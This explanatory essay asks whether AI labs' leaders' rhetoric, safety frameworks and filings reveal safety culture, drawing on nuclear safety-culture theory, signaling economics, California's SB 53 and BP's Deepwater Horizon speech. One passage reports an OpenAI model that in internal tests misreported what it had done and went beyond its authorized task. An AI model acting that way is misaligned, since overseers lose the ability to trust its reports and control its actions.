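# Can leaders' rhetoric and company communications reveal an AI lab's safety culture?

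## Safety culture, and what company statements are supposed to show about it

An organisation's safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how it acts when safety conflicts with speed, cost or revenue. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, face that conflict whenever a test result threatens a launch date. Outsiders cannot observe how the companies make these decisions, but they have access to many company statements, including essays, testimony, interviews, launch posts and policy documents. Many people judge the companies by these statements, and the question is how much the statements reveal about the decisions.

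Two assessments of the same companies suggest how hard it is to judge safety culture from company statements. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic the same mark, 50%, for tone from the top, the attitude to risk that leaders express. Seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. They ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI a failing grade.

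The two results are compatible because the assessors looked at different things. SaferAI's researchers scored only the text of the frameworks, and xAI earned its mark partly by stating that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". A careless company could write the same sentence. The Future of Life Institute's panel also weighed test results, whistleblowing rules and safety incidents. But its members worked from outside the company, using public material and a survey that xAI did not return, so their grade doesn't directly measure culture either.

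Five companies and their leaders will come up most often:

- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models; Dario Amodei is its chief executive.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Sam Altman is its chief executive.
- Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google, makes the Gemini models; Demis Hassabis leads it.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models; Mark Zuckerberg is its founder and chief executive.
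- xAI makes the Grok models under Elon Musk; Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, use its newer name, SpaceXAI.

Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and G42 of Abu Dhabi have also published safety frameworks. The remaining companies on the Future of Life Institute's list are Mistral of France and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

### From Chernobyl to a definition

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), whose experts advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in its report on the Chernobyl accident. Readers asked what the term meant and how anyone could check for it, so INSAG wrote a separate report on it, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That report defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that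 ensure safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention their significance warrants.

INSAG's method for detecting safety culture is to test for attitudes, which are intangible, by looking at the tangible things they lead people to do. One of these is a company's own statement of safety policy, which INSAG called the "primary indication" of commitment at the top, provided the statement makes clear that safety may override production. But INSAG also expected every operator to read its description of a good culture and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added pages of questions that are harder to satisfy with a document, such as whether bonuses depend on output alone, whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, and how thoroughly managers review a significant event and what they change afterwards.

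Answering almost all of those questions requires someone inside the plant. A reader of an AI company's publications can see the item INSAG put first, but very few of the items it added because it doubted the first was enough.

Safety culture has never had a settled definition. IAEA (1998) conceded that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply the principle in practice, and *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists rival definitions that range from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". INSAG's idea of safety as an overriding priority is the useful part for judging AI companies, because it draws attention to cases where safety requires giving something up.

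### What people say and what they take for granted

Most of this literature relies on an account of culture by Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, who distinguished three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can observe, including behaviour, routines and the general climate. Espoused values are what members say they value and how they justify what they do. The deepest level is tacit assumptions, which a group has learned from its own history and no longer thinks to state, and which determine daily behaviour. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014), a draft for the IAEA, gives teamwork as the standard illustration. Most American companies espouse it but reward people individually, because their members tacitly assume that only an individual can be held to account.

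In this scheme, a chief executive's essay about safety is an espoused value. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* reproduces a passage in which Schein advised investigators to look for inconsistencies between what people do and the values in "vision statements, policies, and other managerial communications", and then to ask what drives the behaviour. The essay is useful when compared with what people at the company do, but on its own it shows only what the company wishes to be known for.

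Schein looked for the assumptions by asking groups of workers. A colleague would ask them to name an important rule, then ask whether it was ever acceptable to break it, and why. In one case that no policy document would have revealed, electricity workers in New York had taken off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing.

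Schein also doubted that an organisation has a single safety culture. Executives, engineers and front-line operators each bring assumptions from their own occupations. He quoted an executive who wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program" without noticing that cost was his real concern. AI companies seem likely to have the same divisions. If so, a leader's public statements are evidence mainly about the executives, and the people who run the tests may think quite differently.

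James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial and aviation accidents, divided safety culture into parts in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. In a reporting culture, people report their own errors and near misses, which they will do only in a just culture, where everyone knows which acts deserve punishment. In a flexible culture, whoever has the expertise takes charge in an emergency. In a learning culture, people draw the right conclusions from the reports and act on them. Together these produce what Reason called an informed culture, in which the people who manage a hazardous system know its current condition.

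Reporting matters most, since managers cannot act on a danger nobody has told them about. In 1991, INSAG warned managers against punishing errors in ways that encourage staff to conceal them. *Safety culture*, a briefing from the British engineering institution IET, gives the usual reasons staff stay silent: a complaint is unlikely to lead to action, and it may not be welcome.

Reporting is also where espoused values and practice are easiest to confuse. Stelling and colleagues found strong commitments in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework: an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. These are good rules, but whether Anthropic has a reporting culture depends on whether a worried engineer uses the channel a week before a launch, and on what then happens to the launch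 and the engineer. Safety-climate surveys, in which staff describe how they see their employer's priorities, can provide some of the evidence.

### A shelved model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it was authorized to perform. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Seven weeks later the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

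Several things besides a good safety culture could have led to the decision, so it doesn't prove that the culture is good.

A policy is a written rule, such as one that sets, before testing, how much unauthorised action is too much, but a company can waive its own rules. Safety research produced the tests that revealed the model was misreporting its work, but a company can publish excellent research on deception and still launch the deceptive model. A leader's sincerity is a fact only about that leader's mind. Altman had joined calls for slower AI development earlier that month, and he may have meant every word.

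A good safety culture leads staff to run tests properly as a launch date approaches, report bad results to their managers, and expect someone to act on them. It leads them to do the same next time, even if a rival is about to launch and no reporters are watching.

The shelving is some evidence of that, but it also has a commercial explanation. A model that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its own work is a poor product for the business customers OpenAI wants, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) sets the episode in the context of OpenAI's competition with Anthropic for those customers. In 1991, INSAG discussed a close parallel, in which managers delay a reactor's restart for safety reasons. INSAG considered the managers' discussion of the delay with the staff concerned to be the revealing part. Outsiders know what Jain told the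 press about Astra, but they have no record of the corresponding conversation inside OpenAI.

### Who writes the statements, and for whom

"Company communications" covers documents that differ a good deal in authorship and purpose.

| Communication | Usual writers | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | The leader, with colleagues' comments | Policymakers, researchers, possible recruits, the public |
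| Testimony | The leader, with lawyers and policy staff | Legislators |
| Interviews and social media posts | The leader, sometimes unprepared | Journalists, followers, the company's own staff |
| Launch marketing | Product, research and communications staff | Customers and software developers |
| Safety frameworks | Safety, policy and legal staff | Regulators, outside experts, the company's own staff |
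| System cards (the reports on tests, limits and safeguards that accompany a model) | The teams that trained and tested the model | Researchers, customers, regulators |

What a company says depends partly on whom it is writing for. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, "Safety and alignment" is the sixth of seven headings, after cybersecurity and before pricing. That order suits a page meant to sell a model and doesn't show how the company ranks its priorities. In safety frameworks, the distortion comes from the risk of penalties. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep its promises but also to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development.

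Companies that sell shares to the public also write for investors. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it gave nearly a third of the 335-page document to risks of all kinds, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Unlike a warning in an essay by Amodei, this one also gives the company legal protection, because investors can sue over a serious risk left out of a filing. Long lists of risks are normal in such documents. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the filing as a whole played down the danger to make Anthropic sound like an ordinary company. The risk factors also included Amodei's own reputation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A leader whose reputation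 affects the company's business has commercial reasons to sound responsible, whatever he believes.

### From a leader's words to a company's conduct

Someone who reads an essay by a chief executive and concludes that the company will act carefully is relying on a chain of five claims:

1. The leader believes what the essay says.
2. The leader controls the company.
3. The priority survives competition.
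4. The company's procedures carry it out.
5. Staff follow the procedures.

The inference requires all five claims to be true. The probability of that is the product of each claim's probability, given that the earlier claims are true. If each were 80% likely, to take an illustrative figure, the whole chain would hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so a reader who becomes certain of the leader's sincerity gains little if the procedures are weak.

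Essays and interviews are most direct as evidence of what a leader believes. How much control the leader has depends on corporate structure. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives the company's safety reports. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which is one part of a much larger company, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside the lab can halt a release independently of the executives. A leader's beliefs matter more when the leader has strong control, but fewer people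 can then stop a leader who changes his mind.

Competition can lead a lab to weaken its safety commitments even when its leader is sincere and in charge. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A leader can still believe the danger is real but conclude that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Anthropic warns investors that competition, senior departures and fast growth could pull it away from its mission and so undermine its culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the company's filing.

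Procedures put a priority into practice by giving named people the power to say no. Stelling and colleagues found only one framework, Anthropic's, that documents a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and they could not tell whether that officer makes the decisions or checks them. Staff can have a sensible reason to ignore a clear rule, as Schein's manhole workers did. Similarly, a tester at an AI company might cut an evaluation short to meet a deadline, and the chief executive might never hear of it.

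Engineers can keep up good safety habits that their leader never mentions, so a leader's silence does not show that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may underrate a developer with strong internal practices but little documentation. They gave Google DeepMind 10% for "tone from the top" because its framework contains few leadership commitments, so the score reflects what the company chose to write down.

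## When a statement can distinguish a careful company from a careless one

A careless company can write that it takes safety seriously as easily as a careful one can. Economists have studied this problem for half a century, mostly outside AI. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it proves false. A costly signal is a statement or act that would burden a careless company more than a careful one, so outsiders can learn something from it.

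### What cheap talk can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't picks a message, and the receiver responds with an action. Both care about that action, but they would not choose quite the same one. Crawford and Sobel showed that if the sender's and receiver's interests are close enough, the sender can credibly convey a range in which the truth lies. The ranges get wider as the interests move apart, and beyond a certain point the messages convey nothing.

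Their worked example adapts easily to AI. Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants to rely on the model exactly as much as its safety warrants, while the company wants the public to rely on it by 0.1 more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the reliance it wants and the reliance it gets. The company can then credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3. The public assumes the midpoint of whichever range the company reports, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants a reliance of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so it has no preference between the two messages. Companies with safer models prefer to reassure, and those with less safe models prefer to warn. If the company wanted 0.25 or more of extra reliance, the public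 could learn nothing from its messages.

In this example, a warning means the model is in the bottom 30%, but a reassurance could mean anything from mediocre to excellent. The company gives warnings only because it too would suffer if people trusted a bad model too much. Real AI companies have some similar interest, since an accident would hurt their business. Outsiders don't know how strong this interest is compared with the wish to sell, and it is presumably weaker in a careless company.

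### The separating condition

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can work even when the speaker has every reason to exaggerate. In his model, employers cannot see which applicants are capable, but capable people find it easier to get a degree. If the extra pay for graduates justifies the effort for capable people but not for others, only capable people will study. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the courses taught nothing useful.

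The same logic applies to a company that wants a reputation for care. Let *B* be what the company gains if outsiders believe it is careful, in customers, recruits and gentler regulation. A careful company sends the signal if *B* is greater than the cost to a careful company. A careless one refrains if *B* is less than the cost to a careless company. The signal separates the two when both conditions hold:

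cost to a careful company < *B* < cost to a careless company

Suppose that letting outside testers block its launches would cost a careful company $20 million in expected delays, because most of its models would pass, and a careless company $200 million. If the reputation gained by agreeing is worth $100 million, only careful companies will agree. If it is worth $300 million, careless companies will agree too, and outsiders won't be able to tell the two apart by who has agreed. Economists call this pooling, though the testers may still prevent accidents. If the reputation is worth only $10 million, no company will agree, and outsiders will learn nothing from a refusal.

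Expense alone is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful. A research fund that costs every company $100 million separates rich companies from poor ones. A reputation for safety also becomes more valuable when customers, governments and stock-market investors start asking about safety, so an act that only careful companies would perform in a small market may become worthwhile for everyone. And if a careless company would gain more from the reputation than a careful one, the act will deter it only if it would lose more than that larger gain.

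### How far each kind of evidence should move a reader

Real signals rarely separate careful companies from careless ones perfectly, so it helps to work with probabilities. As an illustration, suppose that 400 of 1,000 companies are careful, and that 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones publish a statement about their commitment to safety. Then 380 careful companies and 480 careless ones publish a statement. A company with a statement therefore has a 380 in 860 chance of being careful, or 44%, which is only slightly above the 40% chance a reader would give it without knowing about the statement.

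Among the companies that publish no statement, 20 are careful and 120 are careless, so the chance that one of them is careful falls to 14%. If half of the careful companies and a tenth of the careless ones perform some costly act, such as cancelling a profitable launch, then 200 careful companies and 60 careless ones perform it, and the chance that one of them is careful rises to 77%.

| Evidence | Careful companies | Careless companies | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is careful |
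|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety statement | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 44% |
| No safety statement | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 14% |
| Costly act | 50% | 10% | 5 | 77% |
| No costly act | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 27% |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the company is careful, divided by its probability if the company is careless. Multiplying the starting odds, here 2 to 3, by this ratio gives the new odds. If every company published the statement, the ratio would be 1, and the reader's estimate of the chance that the company is careful would stay at 40%.

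Silence can therefore be more informative than reassurance, because nearly every company offers reassurance. But the 14% depends on the assumption that careful companies almost never stay silent. Google DeepMind's 10% for tone from the top is a reason to be wary of that assumption, since the score reflected what the company had left out of its framework. Silence is most informative when a statement would be easy to make and nearly every careful company would make it, such as when someone asks whether the company tested a model before launch. xAI's failure to return the Future of Life Institute's survey comes closer to this, though a company might also ignore an advocacy group's questionnaire because it distrusts the group.

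Ten safety statements from one company are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because a company that publishes the first is very likely to publish the other nine, whether or not it is careful. A reader who treated all ten as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times and arrive at a probability of about 79% that the company is careful, slightly higher than after the costly act.

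### Four ways to pay

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote mainly for governments that need to judge one another's intentions, but they included a case study of AI companies. They count a statement or action as costly if the sender will lose something by backing down. This is looser than Spence's condition, since a loss that would be equal for careful and careless companies does not distinguish them. The brief lists four mechanisms, which differ mainly in when the sender incurs the loss.

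Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that brings a penalty only if the company breaks it. This fits Spence's condition well, because a company that intends to keep the promise expects little penalty. But the penalty must be larger than the gain from breaking the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for a state that wants to assure its rivals that it won't use powerful AI against them. An aggressive state can pretend to be restrained until it has the advantage, then break its word. Patell and Guest also doubt that voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if their own country gained by it. An AI company's customers might be just as forgiving if a broken promise brought them a better model sooner.

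Sunk costs are ones a company pays up front, such as a large investment in testing facilities. Careful and careless companies pay about the same for the same building, so the investment distinguishes them only if a careful company gets more use out of it. An investment of a given size also becomes less informative as companies grow. Anthropic's filing to go public includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on the economic effects of AI, and the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The commitment is about 1.2% of that revenue, which any company of that size could afford.

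Installment costs fall in the future, and CSET's examples include sustained verification of AI systems. These costs can differ greatly between companies, because continuing inspection harms a company more if it has more to hide. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting outside evaluators who work within the company. How much outsiders would learn from this depends on what the evaluators may see and whether they may publish their findings.

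The fourth mechanism is reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can earn back later. The brief's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can examine. If buyers will pay extra for them, a careless company will build them too. The investment would be better evidence of care if only a company that used interpretability research to catch faults could earn the money back.

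### Why Anthropic held back Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave two examples of AI companies that had done more than make statements: OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, and Anthropic delayed the release of Claude. Anthropic had an early version in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The three researchers wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off, and they classified the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. They considered OpenAI's system card a less successful signal because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she wrote this, and Altman reportedly quarreled with her shortly before the board crisis of November 2023, telling her that she had harmed the company.

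According to NDTV, Amodei has since said on a podcast that Anthropic could see how powerful the model was and feared that releasing it would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports him saying that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. If both claims are true, the delay is strong evidence of care, because a careless company in the same position would probably have launched.

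But there are other explanations. Anthropic was about two years old and may have lacked the computers and staff to serve a mass market, or it may have thought the product unfinished. It may also have had much to gain from restraint. Its founders had left OpenAI over disagreements about how to develop AI, and a reputation for caution would have helped the company recruit others who shared their worries.

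The size of the sacrifice is also less clear than it looks now, because the strength of the signal depends on what the company expected to lose when it decided. In 2022 few people foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI itself introduced ChatGPT as a research preview. A company that expected to lose a modest amount of business sent a weaker signal than one that knowingly gave up the consumer market to a rival.

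However, hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew in 2022 that it had a model to hold back, so it could not have earned much public credit at the time for the delay. A sacrifice a company makes privately is better evidence of its motives than one it announces, provided someone else can confirm it later.

If, as an illustration, half of careful companies and a tenth of careless ones would have held Claude back, the delay raises the chance that Anthropic was careful from 40% to 77%. If the commercial reasons would have led a quarter of careless companies to hold it back, the chance rises only to 57%. Internal documents from 2022 on what Anthropic expected to lose from the delay could help settle which figure is closer. Without them, the delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but by less than the brief implied.

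The delay is also evidence about the company as it was in 2022. Models of costly signals usually assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that it can change, because new people take over the decisions or the same people change their goals. They add that how a sender behaves when weak may be a poor guide to how it behaves when strong. Both warnings are about states, but they also apply to a start-up that has grown into a company with billions in revenue. By Amodei's account, Anthropic held back alone in 2022. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as treating a slowdown in frontier development as something the whole industry would have to do together.

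### Signals that change their meaning

The delay was hard to imitate, since a company needs a powerful model before it can withhold one. Most signals of care are easier to copy. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, proposes studying everything a developer visibly does as a possible signal that its technology is good for society, whether or not the developer intended it as one. She uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A published list of ethical principles is easy to fake, while an independent audit should be harder, at least if the auditor chooses what to examine. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical commitment becomes a meaningful signal only if the companies that make such statements do in fact behave better.

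She illustrates this with a simple game. One player sees how a coin lands and sends one of two messages to the other player, who guesses heads or tails. Neither message means anything at first. If both players want the guess to be right, they settle on a code through trial and error, and either code works. The messages get their meaning entirely from how they match the coin. If the first player began to send the "heads" message whatever the coin showed, the second would soon have no reason to listen.

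Safety frameworks have also become less informative. When the first developers published them, nobody required it, so outsiders could learn something about a company from its decision to publish. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues assessed them. California now requires large developers to publish one. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and those that sign must supply a framework to the regulator. Outsiders can now learn very little about a company from the fact that it has a framework. They have to look for commitments that go beyond the legal minimum and that rivals have not copied, and these will lose their value too if enough companies adopt the same wording.

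Rosenstock warns that companies which know how others interpret a signal may learn to produce it without the behaviour it is supposed to indicate. This can happen without anyone lying. If companies that talk about safety attract more customers and recruits, they will grow and others will imitate them, so the talk will spread whether or not companies become more careful. A misleading signal is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended to mislead.

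The same signal can also mean different things to different people. A researcher may take a founder's warning about extinction as a sign of seriousness, while an investor may take it as a sign that the product is extremely powerful. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though the company admitted that safety might not keep up. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, so an outside reader may see a sacrifice where the company does not.

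Rosenstock also notes that a company may be unable to send the most expensive signals and still compete successfully. In Spence's terms, the cost is too high even for a careful company. A competitive market could therefore contain careful companies that never make a large visible sacrifice because they couldn't survive one, and a reader who waited for such a sacrifice would underrate them.

### How the law raises the price of a false statement

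Legal penalties for false statements can help distinguish a careful company from a careless one. If a court or regulator enforces them, a careful company can truthfully describe its practices at little extra cost, while a careless company that makes the same claims risks a fine. The threat deters a careless company only when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the false statement. If the company expected to gain $90 million and saw a one in ten chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $900 million.

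California's SB 53 caps the fine for each violation of a developer's own framework at $1 million, which is far below that. Based on a figure in Hindustan Times, Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 16 minutes of revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and the publicity might hurt more than the money, but the amount itself is unlikely to decide whether a large company delays a launch. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it, and that they traded away provisions on liability.

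Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Each company writes the framework that the state then holds it to, and a company that promises to "consider" a pause can comply by holding a meeting about it. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which makes a violation hard for a prosecutor to prove. A reader can learn more from specific promises than from vague ones, because the specific ones expose a company to a fine.

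SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition covers essays and interviews as well as the framework.

The chance of being punished for a false statement depends on whether anyone checks it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. According to the report, as of November 2026 California had yet to make basic choices, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The report also urges the state to strengthen its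 capacity for evaluation. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) Until the state makes those choices, outsiders cannot estimate how likely a company is to be punished for a false statement. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The Federal Trade Commission can use older, nationwide rules on deceptive claims to act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. Investigators can check a claim such as "We tested this model for cyberattack skills before release" against records. They can check almost nothing in "Safety is at the heart of everything we do," so a careless company can publish that statement with little legal risk.

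Companies choose their words most carefully when they sell shares. After submitting a confidential draft of its filing, Anthropic published a notice in June 2026 that contains little beyond the facts and a disclaimer that the company was not offering securities for sale. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material risk, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Companies therefore have reason to emphasize risks over reassurances, the opposite of what they do in marketing.

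In its October filing, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reports. These are serious admissions, but a careless company's lawyers would have recommended similar ones, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's culture. A firm description of who can stop a launch would be stronger evidence, because the company could be sued if it were untrue. Anthropic's claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company", which Hindustan Times quotes, is too vague to create that legal risk.

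Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, that is mildly unfavourable evidence. A company that expects to give up revenue for safety has a legal reason to warn investors beforehand, so that they cannot later complain that it hid the policy. But bankers who want to sell the shares would press careful and careless companies alike for softer wording.

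According to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, Anthropic faced a dilemma. If it used the terms its own researchers use, it would give its opponents in court a signed admission that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous, but milder terms would contradict an alignment lead on its staff who had already spoken publicly. The article also argues that the rules on risk factors are written as if the worst outcome were financial. Shareholders can sue when a false statement costs them money, but securities law has no comparable remedy for others harmed by a catastrophe.

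## Studies of executives' language and company values in other industries

Older industries have a longer record than AI labs of what executives said and what their companies then did. Researchers have used it to study whether outsiders can learn much about a company's conduct from its executives' language or the values it advertises. Only some of this work concerns safety, and the rest deals with honesty, legal compliance and accounting, where companies leave better records.

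### Tony Hayward's speech to BP's shareholders

Tony Hayward, chief executive of the oil company BP, spoke at its annual general meeting on 15 April 2010. Five days later, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers and injured 17, according to HR Reporter's *New research says CEOs have a vital — but indirect — influence*. BP removed Hayward a few months later.

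Amernic and Craig (2017), in *CEO speeches and safety culture*, studied the speech by close reading, interpreting its wording and emphasis rather than measuring them. They also read transcripts of 18 other speeches Hayward had given before the explosion. They concluded that his language contributed to an ideology of economic efficiency and cost control that was inconsistent with an enduring safety culture. In their view, a chief executive's language helps create a culture as well as reflecting it. If they are right, staff who keep hearing about costs will learn to prioritize them.

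In the full text, available in BP's *AGM Speeches* (2010), Hayward called safety "our number one priority". He reported fewer injuries, fewer major incidents caused by failing equipment, and fewer leaks. He also described a common system for managing operations, which BP had installed at 70 sites and would extend to the rest that year.

But Hayward gave far more of the speech to efficiency than to safety. BP had cut its cash costs by more than $4 billion in a year and its headcount by about 7,500, and he said it could still become more efficient in drilling. He used "safe" or "safety" four times and "efficient" or "efficiency" 18 times, although six of the 18 were about energy and the climate, not BP's costs. He presented the deepest well the industry had ever drilled as an achievement and did not mention its hazards. He promised to pursue cost efficiency "vigorously" while keeping safety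 first, but did not describe any occasion when BP had given up one for the other.

### Reading the speech without knowing what came next

Amernic and Craig chose to study BP after the disaster, so they read the speech knowing that a rig exploded soon afterward. Talk of cost-cutting sounds ominous with that knowledge, but it's much less clear that it should have alarmed a shareholder in the audience.

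A week after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Financial Times article *Safety lessons in a dangerous industry* judged that BP's general safety performance had continued to improve under its chief executive, Tony Hayward. The article called it "somewhat unfair" to connect the explosion with BP's earlier accidents, which included a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery and a 2006 oil spill at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska.

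The study also had no comparison company. How much Hayward's language suggests carelessness depends on how often the heads of careful oil companies talk the same way. Most of them probably talk about costs a great deal at annual meetings, because they are addressing the company's owners. If 90% of careless companies' leaders and 75% of careful ones' used such language, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2 in favour of carelessness. Amernic and Craig examined one careless company and no careful ones, which is too little to estimate either percentage.

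A talk published by Safe Work Australia, a government agency, compares BP with ExxonMobil, which drilled a similar well in the Gulf. ExxonMobil's drillers knew they should speak up if they were uneasy, and managers listened to them despite the cost and the likely criticism from Wall Street. At BP, some contractors voiced unease, but nobody in the company stopped the work. The speaker also chose this pair with hindsight, and compared only the companies' actions, not their executives' language. Someone could still read the speeches that ExxonMobil's chief executive gave in the same years. If he talked about costs as much as Hayward did, the language Amernic and Craig identified would not have distinguished the two companies.

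In April 2010, BP's history was probably a better guide than anything in the speech. ProPublica noted that after each major accident, BP's executives had expressed remorse and offered a plausible plan. John Browne, Hayward's predecessor, did so after Texas City, and Bob Malone, the head of BP's American business, did so after Texas City and Prudhoe Bay. Hayward then gave a long analysis of what was wrong. Someone who had followed this history had good reason to discount another promise.

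The improving figures in the speech may have been accurate. In *BP*, an investigation for *Fortune*, Elkind, Whitford and Burke (2011) blamed a safety philosophy that focused too much on "spilled coffee" and too little on drilling disasters. Slips and burns have different causes from oil well failures, so a company can reduce these injuries while a well failure becomes more likely.

### Advice on how to sound committed to safety

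In a later paper, *Using “CEO-speak” to prioritize a safety culture*, Craig and Amernic (2023) recommend that chief executives use the word "safety", avoid platitudes about it, convey genuine commitment, cite meaningful measures of safety performance, and not ignore operating risks. They drew their evidence mainly from the words of the chief executive of Norfolk Southern, an American railway, in the year before one of its trains derailed and spilled toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. As in their earlier work, they chose the company because of its accident.

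Hayward's speech shows how hard it would be to use this advice as a test. He used the word and cited measures, but he left out the risks of deepwater drilling, and "number one priority" is arguably a platitude. Whether he conveyed genuine commitment depends on the listener.

Publishing the advice also makes the features easier to imitate, or more "fakeable" in Rosenstock's term. In an afternoon, a speechwriter can add the word "safety", remove the platitudes and insert a paragraph on operating risks, and an AI company could ask its own model to do the same. Citing performance measures takes more effort because the company must first collect them, but it can still choose the ones that look good. Craig and Amernic's list may therefore help executives who only want to sound committed to safety as well as those who sincerely want to lead on it.

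### Advertised values and employees' experience

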